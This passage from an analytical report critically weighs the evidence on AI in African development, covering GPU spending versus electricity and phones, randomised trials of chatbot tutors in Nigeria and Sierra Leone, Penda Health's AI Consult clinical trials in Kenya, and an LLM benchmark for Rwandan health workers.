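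A busy regional centre could pass that test, but a national one in Malawi, with a handful of research groups and a few ministries as customers, probably couldn't. This is a good argument for the African Union's strategy, which favours shared regional infrastructure over 55 separate national systems. In April 2025, 49 African countries endorsed a declaration that included a $60 billion Africa AI Fund.

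Money from a fund like that could be spent on other things. The table shows what Cassava's $720 million would buy at various prices. The costs of electricity connections and speech recordings are assumptions, and the others come from figures above or in the discussion of access in Malawi.

| Spending $720 million on | Cost of each | What it buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs in African data centres | $60,000 | 12,000 chips |
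| Renting H100s abroad | $7.32 an hour | About 11,200 chips for one year |
| Household electricity connections | $500 (assumed) | 1.44 million households |
| Entry-level smartphones | $40 | 18 million phones |
| A chatbot paid for by the token | $7.20 per user per year | 20 million users for five years |
| Recorded and transcribed speech | $250 an hour (assumed) | 2.9 million hours |

In Malawi, 1.44 million connections would reach about 6 million people, well over a third of those without electricity. They would have light, refrigeration and a way to charge a phone, whatever happens with AI. The 20 million chatbot users are hypothetical, because most Malawians are offline. The best reason to spend on power and connectivity before chips is that AI people can't reach is wasted. The IMF's estimate of a 4% gain for the region also assumes that power and connectivity are in place.

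A government that cares about local languages could buy speech recordings and still have nearly all its money left for other things. At the assumed price, 4,000 hours of Chichewa costs $1 million, about as much as 17 of Cassava's chips.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the $720 million is private money. Investors who put it into GPUs expect customers to pay them back, and they wouldn't otherwise spend it on wiring villages in Malawi. Private compute costs the public little as long as the state doesn't guarantee it. The comparison does apply to Kenya's capacity payments, which would have come out of the same budget as schools and power lines.

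Data centres might even help expand the power supply, because a large customer that signs a long contract makes a new geothermal plant easier to finance, and households could share the extra electricity. Awonusi worries instead that the electricity deals behind AI factories will create private islands of reliable power inside unreliable public systems. The Greek company Amaco has proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in Mombasa whose power would be entirely separate from the national grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). That would avoid the shortage that worried Ruto, but households on the grid wouldn't get any of the new power unless Kenya required the company to sell them some as a condition of its permit.

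## An AI tutor in Nigerian schools

In June and July 2024, a World Bank team tested an after-school AI tutor in Benin City, in southern Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country. The team chose by lottery which pupils got a place. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that pupils with places scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than those without. A World Bank blog post about the trial, also titled *From chalkboards to chatbots*, describes this gain as "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks".

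The pupils probably did learn more English because of the programme. The two years are much harder to defend.

### How the trial worked

The team picked nine public secondary schools that already had computer labs. It told all their first-year senior pupils, who are typically 15, about the programme and gave them ten days to sign up. About 52% did. The lottery gave places to 657 of them and put the other 671 in the control group, who had only their normal classes.

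The pupils who signed up for extra English were not clearly stronger than their classmates, though they may have been unusually keen. They had scored 0.09 standard deviations above the others in the first-term exams and 0.15 below them in the second.

The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions, two a week. About 30 pupils attended each session, working in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The first session introduced Copilot and its risks, such as invented facts. Each later session covered a topic from the English curriculum. The teacher gave the pairs an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, to explain and ask questions instead of giving answers, and to use names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria. The pairs then chatted freely with Copilot while the teacher walked round and kept them on task. Each session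 ended with a class discussion. The teachers had three days of training and did not teach the topic themselves.

Power cuts and internet failures were common, though the chatbot worked for most of the sessions. Many pupils struggled to create accounts in the first weeks. Some teachers also let pupils from the control group into the sessions, which would make the measured gain smaller than the true one.

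### What the pupils gained

At the end, both groups took a multiple-choice test on paper, mostly on English, with the rest on AI and basic digital skills. They also took their schools' usual end-of-year English exam. The table gives the effect of being offered a place, in standard deviations. The last column adjusts for pupils who missed the tests.

| Measure | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Adjusted for missing pupils |
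| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole test | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.44 | 0.27 |
| English questions | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.37 | 0.19 |
| AI questions | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Digital skills questions | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.29 | 0.10 |
| School's English exam | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.34 | 0.13 |

The commonly quoted figure of 0.31 includes what pupils learned about AI, a subject in which the control group had no lessons. The English result is a fairer summary of the programme's effect.

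The school exam is the best evidence that pupils' English improved in general, because the schools ran it independently and it covered much more than the programme did. But the pupils sat it on 12 July, the day after the last session, and there was no later follow-up, so the trial doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

De Simone and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025), released in December, gives the same headline numbers as the May 2025 paper. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who check research for the World Bank, ran the code on a new computer and reproduced every table and chart of results. The only discrepancy is in rounding, with the English effect given as 0.23 in the abstract and 0.238 in the paper's table.

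The main weakness in the data is missing pupils, which rerunning the code can't fix. Only 759 of the 1,328 pupils in the lottery took the final test, 64% of those with places and 50% of the control group. If the weaker pupils with places stayed away from the test, the comparison overstates the programme's effect. One of the two ways De Simone and colleagues dealt with this was to give more weight to tested pupils who resembled the missing ones in school, sex and earlier scores. With this weighting, shown in the last column of the table, the effect on the school exam shrinks by about a third.

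They also calculated a worst and a best case for the whole test, but the resulting range of 0.26 to 0.33 looks too narrow. The 14-point difference in attendance implies that roughly 92 of the 422 tested pupils with places would have skipped the test had they lost the lottery. If those 92 were all top scorers, removing them would lower their group's average by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which would wipe out the gain. Such an extreme case is unlikely because the tested pupils in both groups had similar scores in earlier exams, but the missing pupils still leave more doubt than the published range implies.

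Much of the gain also came from one school. Leaving out Idia College, which supplied about a third of the pupils, cuts the effect from 0.31 to 0.16, with an interval that just includes zero. Leaving out any other school gives an effect between 0.29 and 0.36. The paper attributes the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and doesn't by itself halve it. The effect at Idia must have been about 0.6, several times the effect across the other eight schools.

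### Who gained most

The programme raised girls' scores by 0.38 standard deviations, but the estimated effect for boys was close to zero, at −0.04. Over three-quarters of the tested pupils were girls, so the estimate for boys is imprecise and consistent with anything from a loss of 0.38 to a gain of 0.30. De Simone and colleagues warn that a girls-only school with poor earlier results influenced the difference. Even so, the results for boys don't support the blog post's statement that the programme benefited all students.

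Pupils who were already doing well gained more. The estimated effect was 0.46 for a pupil who scored one standard deviation above average in the second-term exam and 0.16 for a pupil who scored one standard deviation below. Pupils from better-off homes also gained more, perhaps because many poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. Tutoring that raises the average score in this way can widen the gap between pupils in the same classroom. Stronger business owners likewise gained more from an AI adviser in Kenya.

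Pupils with places attended 72% of the sessions on average, about 13 hours in all. Flooding, teachers' strikes and after-school jobs kept some away. The paper estimates a gain of about 0.03 standard deviations per session and projects a gain of 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year with perfect attendance. This is more than the two standard deviations that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984 for one-to-one human tutoring.

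The projection is hard to believe. The 0.03 comes from dividing the overall effect by the number of sessions attended, which assumes that pupils learn as much in their fortieth session as in their fourth. The pupils who came most often scored higher, but they may have been the most motivated. A year-long trial would show whether the projection is right.

### How 0.31 becomes two years

The conversion into years of schooling is a single division:

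years of schooling = effect of the programme ÷ what pupils normally gain in a year

The paper equates 0.238 standard deviations with 1.5 years of schooling and 0.31 with 2 years. Both conversions imply that a Nigerian pupil normally gains about 0.16 in a year. The programme's effect therefore looks large when expressed in years partly because pupils normally learn so little in one. If they normally gained 0.5 a year, a gain of 0.31 would equal about seven months of schooling.

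It is reasonable to tell a Nigerian education minister how a programme compares with what schools now achieve, but "two years of learning" wrongly suggests that the pupils covered two years of the curriculum. They answered somewhat more questions correctly on a test that closely followed the six weeks of lessons. The two-year figure also counts questions on AI and digital skills, which don't belong in a comparison with normal progress in English.

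De Simone and colleagues also give a second conversion, which gets much less attention and compares the gain with schooling in a top-performing country, where pupils learn more in a year. On that scale, the English effect equals 0.3 years of schooling if it lasts one year, and 0.9 years if it lasts for the three years of school the pupils have left. The same gain can therefore equal anywhere from 0.3 to 2 years of schooling, depending on the comparison used and how long the gain lasts.

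### Costs and benefits

The pilot cost $31,669, or $48 for each of the 657 pupils with places. The paper estimates that every dollar spent will bring between $161 and $260 in extra lifetime earnings. The calculation has four steps.

1. The English gain raises a pupil's wages by 14%. This uses the link between test scores and pay in Kenya, because the team had no such data for Nigeria.
2. Income per person is $6,020 a year, of which workers receive between 46.5% and 74.8%. A 14% rise is then worth $392 to $630 a year.
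3. The pupil starts work at 20 and earns the extra amount every year for 40 years. Counting future money at a discount of 3% a year, this is worth $7,767 to $12,517 today.
4. Dividing by $48 gives 161 to 260.

The second step divides two figures that are in different units. The $6,020 is in purchasing-power dollars, which economists adjust upwards because prices are lower in Nigeria, while the $48 is in ordinary dollars at the market exchange rate. If Nigerian income per person is about $1,500 in ordinary dollars (a rough assumption), the ratio falls to between 40 and 65. That would still be excellent, but it would put the programme within, rather than above, the range of 8 to 156 that the paper gives for other education programmes in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

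The third step matters even more, because it assumes that a gain measured the day after the programme raises pay for four decades. If 90% of the gain faded before the pupils started work, the corrected ratio would be 4 to 6.5.

The cost estimate is also incomplete. It includes data and wear on the computers during the pilot, but not electricity or school buildings, and the schools already had labs. If a school without a lab had to spend $10,000 on 15 computers and solar panels that last five years, the lab would cost $2,000 a year. Running five afternoons a week, it could serve 75 pupils per round. One round a year would add $27 per pupil, bringing the total to $75, while six rounds would add about $4 per pupil. The missing costs therefore wouldn't undermine the case for the programme in a school that used its lab regularly.

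A lack of electricity and internet access is a bigger obstacle to starting an AI tutoring program. In Sierra Leone, a low-income country, 34% of secondary schools had electricity in 2020 and 8% had internet access, according to *Could AI Leapfrog the Web* (2025). Among primary schools, 6% had electricity and 1% had internet access.

### Was it the chatbot?

The control pupils went home while the others got about 13 extra hours of English with a chatbot, a trained teacher, a partner and a lesson plan. The trial measured the combined effect of the extra lessons and the chatbot. The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* acknowledges, "We cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone."

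They still think the chatbot was central, for two reasons. Human tutoring tends to have little effect unless it is one-to-one or in very small groups, so a teacher supervising a full lab probably couldn't have achieved this alone. Other tutoring programmes in the region have produced more modest gains, often despite smaller groups and more hours.

Those arguments are sensible, but they rest on comparisons with trials that used different tests on different pupils. An Indian trial that De Simone and colleagues cite suggests a different conclusion. Middle-school pupils who used adaptive learning software after school for four and a half months gained 0.23 standard deviations in Hindi and 0.37 in mathematics. The software chose exercises from a prepared bank to suit each pupil and contained no generative AI. Perhaps pupils in crowded schools gain from almost anything that gives them extra practice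 at their own level. A chatbot would then be one way to provide that practice without anyone having to write thousands of exercises first.

De Simone and colleagues suggest that future trials add groups to separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the chatbot, and another group that gets one-to-one tutoring from a teacher.

### Trials in Ghana and Sierra Leone

A second positive result comes from Ghana, another lower-middle-income country, where pupils got a phone for one hour a week and used Rori, an AI maths tutor that works through a messaging app. According to De Simone and colleagues, Henkel and colleagues found that these pupils gained 0.36 standard deviations more than pupils without access.

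The most useful comparison comes from Sierra Leone, because the AI there replaced some ordinary lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. A lottery assigned half the classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. Pupils shared devices in pairs and used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions. Control classes had the usual four periods, and their teachers had the same training.

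| Trial | Income group | How pupils used the software | Effect (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria, English | Lower-middle | GPT-4, about 13 extra hours | 0.24 |
| Ghana, maths | Lower-middle | Rori, one hour a week | 0.36 |
| Sierra Leone, maths | Low | Gemini, about 15 hours in place of lessons | 0.26 |
| India, Hindi and maths | Lower-middle | Adaptive software without generative AI, after school | 0.23 and 0.37 |

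Extra time can't explain the gain in Sierra Leone, which lends some support to the Nigerian result too. An outside company wrote the test and scored it without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The interval around the gain is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial also had money and staff that an ordinary school lacks, including a monitor at each school who charged the devices and fixed faults. Google, which makes Gemini, ran the study with funding from its own charity and the Gates Foundation.

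Results differed by grade. Pupils in grade 8 gained about 0.35, while those in grade 7 did slightly worse than their control group, by 0.08. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so this could be chance, but the younger pupils show no sign of a benefit. As in Nigeria, pupils who started stronger gained more. Google names motivation, reading and digital skills as the likely barriers for the rest, although initial reading scores did not predict how much pupils gained.

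*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google's summary of the trial, also converts the gain into years. It reports 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, assuming that pupils in poorer countries normally gain between 0.15 and 0.21 a year. The control classes in Port Loko improved by 0.007 over the nine weeks, and dividing the gain by that figure would give 37 school terms. The conversion therefore means little where normal progress is close to zero.

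The two trials also allow a rough comparison of old and new models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro, which the pupils in Sierra Leone used in late 2025, are far more capable than the GPT-4 of mid-2024. Pupils gained about 0.016 standard deviations per hour with Gemini, and about 0.018 per hour in English with GPT-4. The subjects and tests differ too much for a firm conclusion, but pupils didn't clearly learn faster with the better models. How long pupils can concentrate, how well they read, or how the teacher runs the lesson may limit their progress.

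### Teachers as the users

Helping teachers requires far fewer devices than helping pupils, and many teachers already own a phone. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web* studied teachers in Sierra Leone who had access to an AI chatbot through WhatsApp, which 91% of surveyed teachers use every day. In an average month, 53% of them used the chatbot at least once, while only 25% said they used web search for teaching at least monthly. They might want help because primary classes have 42 pupils per teacher and the median teacher surveyed had completed only two training courses in three years.

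These counts of use don't show whether the pupils learned more. The teachers in Google's trial said they had learned new ways to explain fractions and ratios from Gemini, which would be a lasting benefit if it carried over to lessons without the chatbot, but the trial wasn't designed to measure that. An earlier paper on a chatbot for Sierra Leonean teachers, *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools* (2023), discloses that three of its authors worked for FabInc, which developed the chatbot, or for FabData.

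### Failures, and use without a teacher

Technology in schools has a poor record when the teaching around it stays the same. Peru spent about $180 million on laptops for pupils. J-PAL's *AI for social good* reports that an evaluation after ten years found these pupils marginally worse off than pupils without laptops. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, finds that adaptive software works consistently when it adds to classroom teaching and has mixed results when it replaces that teaching. The gain in Port Loko is a partial exception, since the software replaced normal lessons but teachers planned and led the new ones.

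Another risk of chatbots is that pupils copy the answers. A trial in Türkiye, an upper-middle-income country, found that unrestricted access to GPT harmed pupils' learning because they used it to get through practice questions quickly. Prompts that made the chatbot behave like a tutor reduced the harm. The Nigerian and Sierra Leonean programmes both had such safeguards, and in Port Loko only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution.

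Most pupils who use AI do so without a lesson plan or a supervisor. The World Bank post *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* warns that the effects of such use could outweigh the gains from carefully designed programmes. It discusses a study that followed pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county for two and a half years from 2022 and linked AI use to a loss of learning. The study did not assign AI use at random, so its evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. China is also an upper-middle-income country, where far more teenagers own smartphones than in Sierra Leone.

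Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review published in November, counts 52 studies that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in its March edition, but still calls the evidence sparse. Poorer countries especially need studies of unsupervised use, because coursework already makes up a larger share of Claude use there than in rich countries. Many more pupils may be doing homework with a free chatbot on a borrowed phone than using AI in a supervised lab.

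## A clinical assistant in Kenya: two studies, two answers

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi in Kenya, a lower-middle-income country. In 2025 it tested AI Consult, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes while the patient is still there. Two research teams with some members in common measured the effect. Penda and OpenAI found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. A randomised trial that began four days after their study ended found no clear difference in patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without.

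The two results are compatible because Penda and OpenAI counted mistakes in clinicians' notes, while the trial tracked what happened to patients. Even if the tool cuts treatment errors by 13%, the effect on patients over two weeks is probably too small for a trial of nearly 10,000 people to detect.

### What the clinical officer sees

Clinical officers, who aren't doctors, treat most of Penda's patients. They train for three years, then spend a year as supervised interns. They see everything from colds to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries.

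The officer types the visit into an electronic medical record, which has fields for the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Whenever the officer finishes one of these fields and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o what the officer has typed so far, without the patient's name. It also sends a summary of the relevant treatment guidelines and some facts about Penda's clinics. The reply takes under three seconds on average and appears as a colour:

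- Green is a tick, meaning the model found no problem.
- Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore, for moderate concerns.
- Red is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, for serious concerns such as missing vital signs.

The officer can still overrule a red alert. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri then listened to his chest, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

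Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. In 2024, an early version ran only when the officer pressed a button, and officers used it in 47% of visits over three months. A later version at first checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

That version also gave some bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 of its replies and found harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. Some mistakes came from local shorthand. For example, the model read "FGC", which an officer had used for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Officers adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases. The tool removed or reduced the risk in only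 about a fifth of the notes that were unsafe to begin with. The reviewers found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the study by Penda and OpenAI. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The comparison covers nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians, 57 with the tool and 49 without. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

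To count errors, OpenAI selected 108 doctors from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which had involved AI. They scored each record from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The results start on 1 March, after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

| Aspect of care | Fewer errors with AI | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
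| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical history and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits means the error rate fell by about 7 percentage points. If that was a 13% reduction, the rate fell from about 57% to about 49%, so these doctors found a treatment error in roughly half of all visits even with the tool. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only about 4% of those who answered said they weren't feeling better. Most of what the doctors counted as errors can't have done much harm in the short run.

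The doctors also rated the visits from the notes alone. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A fuller note can make the same care look better. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead of the doctors, it found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because one model was grading notes that another had checked. Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but because they didn't know which visits had used AI, this probably hid some of the tool's effect rather than exaggerating it.

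Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. Of those whose clinicians had the AI, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. More than 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

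The software alone did much less. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. Many officers were clicking past red alerts, so Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool. It also told officers how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

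### The trial of patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the randomised trial, which assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 participating patients at all 16 clinics. The main analysis covers 9,347 of them, because the researchers couldn't reach some patients and excluded others who had seen more than one officer.

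The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and advice but had no part in the design or analysis. The trial was not wholly independent of Penda, however, because two of its authors, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in the company and were lead authors of the earlier study.

Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the doctors knew whether the patient's officer had used AI.

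Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI and 94 of 4,654 without. The team compared the groups with an odds ratio:

odds = patients whose treatment failed ÷ patients whose treatment did not

odds ratio = odds with AI ÷ odds without AI

The odds of failure were 102 ÷ 4,591, or 0.0222, with AI and 94 ÷ 4,560, or 0.0206, without. The raw odds ratio was therefore 1.08, so patients did slightly worse with AI. But after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the ratio was 0.77, so the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Odds and probabilities are almost the same for an event this rare, so the risk was also about 23% lower. The confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the risk could be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher.

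### Why the adjustment reversed the result

The two groups of officers worked in different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the group without AI, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with differences between clinics.

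An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 15 failures in 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 failures in 3,000 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 105 failures in 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the total is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group came from clinic A. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion, and the team's adjustment does roughly that.

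The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, and it was the main analysis. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, which calls for some caution, especially because some clinics had few patients in one group. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Korom and colleagues had less imbalance within clinics because Penda randomised separately in each one.

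### How large a trial would settle it

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Smaller improvements need far more patients. A standard formula gives the number per group:

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table doubles the result to cover both groups. Like the trial, it then adds 50% because each officer sees many patients, and enough extra to make up for losing 10% of them.

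| Failure rate with AI, if 2% without | Reduction | Patients needed in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00% | 50% | About 7,700 |
| 1.54% | 23% | About 43,000 |
| 1.74% | 13% | About 142,000 |

The trial recruited enough patients for the first row. It would have needed over four times as many to confirm the 23% reduction it estimated. The 13% row shows what would happen if failures fell by the same proportion as treatment errors did in the study by Penda and OpenAI. This assumption is generous, because some failures are unrelated to the officer's decisions, but a reduction of that size would still prevent fewer than 3 failures per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

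Hospital admissions and deaths were even rarer, affecting 14 patients with AI and 17 without. The team decided against extending the trial to measure them because that would have required more than 100,000 patients.

The trial's results may also understate what AI Consult can do. The trial added no incentives for officers to act on alerts, whereas Penda had coached officers during the earlier study. Some officers in the control group had probably used the tool until a few days before the trial began. Korom and colleagues found that officers with AI Consult learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. If that habit lasted, the control group still had some of the tool's benefit during the trial.

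These are reasons to keep testing, but they aren't evidence that patients got better. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, and there may be none.

### Better notes, ignored alerts and cheaper antibiotics

The trial did find better records. The family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher when officers had AI. The odds ratio for a better-rated treatment plan was 1.71 (interval 1.25 to 2.34). If 70% of plans were good without the tool, that would mean 80% were good with it, because the odds would rise from 2.33 (70 ÷ 30) to 4 (80 ÷ 20). Some of the improvement may be the model's own writing, because the software let officers copy its suggestions into their notes.

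The doctors also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors thought 72% of the officers' decisions about the advice were unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, officers seem to have lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

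Prescribing did not clearly change. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without. The doctors judged the decision to give or withhold antibiotics correct for 42% of these patients with AI and 46% without. Only 315 patients had such a fever, so the trial could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

The model cost $0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI, perhaps because officers chose cheaper ones. If that saving is real, it is almost four times the cost of the model. However, the team looked for it only after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes the record system, the software and the coaching. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time that Korom and colleagues measured had disappeared. Officers may also have been putting less effort into answering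 alerts than before.

### Why better decisions may not make patients healthier

Most people who visit a clinic like Penda's recover whatever the officer does. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up by themselves. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly in such cases. An officer who stops giving antibiotics for colds is practising better medicine, but the patients recover no faster. The benefit comes later and goes mostly to other people, because bacteria become resistant more slowly.

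Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of treating a chronic disease. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over many years. Correct alerts do little for patients who don't get the test or medicine they need. In the trial, only 17% of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment in the AI group, compared with 24% in the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, the clinics assessed adults for diabetes risk and classed about half as at risk, but tested only about 5% of that half.

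The trial's measure could even miss a large benefit. If the baby with the heart defect had seen an officer without AI, he would probably have gone home with a cold that cleared up within two weeks. Unless someone discovered the heart defect in that time, the trial would have counted his treatment as a success.

None of this shows that better notes lead to better health. An overall rating of the notes covers both steps that save lives, such as giving oxygen to a child who needs it, and many that make no difference to the patient.

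### From Nairobi to a rural public clinic

AI Consult can check only what someone types. Penda has used electronic records since 2017, and its clinics have laboratories and pharmacies on site. Even so, it had to coach some officers to type during the visit instead of afterwards. A rural clinic that keeps paper records would need computers, power and a connection before it could install the tool. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, which pays for much of the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in poor countries, said that many African primary health facilities lack internet access and some lack power (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*).

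The advice might matter more in such a clinic if the clinic were equipped to act on it. Penda already had regular audits and an older system of automatic reminders, which had raised the share of care that followed national guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. That left less for AI to improve. Rural patients may also be sicker, so a wrong decision would more often do harm. But advice to order a blood test is no use to a clinic without a laboratory, and a correct prescription doesn't help if the medicine is out of stock.

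The diseases differ too. Only 59 of the 9,347 patients in the trial received a malaria drug, so the result provides almost no evidence about malaria, which dominates the work of community health workers in Rwanda.

### Community health workers in Rwanda

Rwanda, a low-income country, has about 60,000 community health workers, who usually have little formal training and handle common illnesses in their own communities. About 70% of their cases are malaria, according to the technology minister, Paula Ingabire.

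*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI could answer these workers' questions. The team asked 101 workers in four districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda based on typical cases, then transcribed and translated the recordings and kept 5,609 questions. Five models and a group of Rwandan doctors and nurses answered them, and experts rated the answers to about 500 of the questions on 11 criteria.

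The best models, Gemini 2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and Gemini 2 beat the doctors by 0.83 points on average. The models scored about 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but still did better than the clinicians. The exception was Meditron, a medical model whose Kinyarwanda answers were unusable. An answer cost $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, which took 30% more tokens. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026) reports that models also did well on written cases from Kenya.

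The Rwandan result is the best evidence so far that frontier models know enough to advise health workers in a low-income country, but no patient took part. The clinicians' short answers scored poorly for leaving out important information, which a quick follow-up question might fix, but they also trailed the best models' answers on every other criterion. The team had trained the workers to include every relevant detail, and nurses threw out 1,534 recordings, about a fifth of the total, for being unclear or incomplete. In the field, workers would send unclear or incomplete questions too.

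Checking the answers would cost far more than producing them. If each of Rwanda's 60,000 workers asked one question every working day, they would ask about 15 million a year. At $0.0044 each, the answers would cost $66,000. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that having experts review them would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its experts. A health ministry would have to check a small sample or find a reliable way to check answers automatically.

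*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes the next step, a planned field study in Rwanda. Health workers there already follow a national decision tree, which the government has put into a smartphone app. By December 2024 the app had reached 1,500 of these workers, or about 2.5%. A language model could help workers with cases that don't fit the tree, but only if they have a suitable phone. The study will be observational, so it should show whether the advice is good but will provide weaker evidence on whether it helps patients recover.

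### Programmes for African clinics

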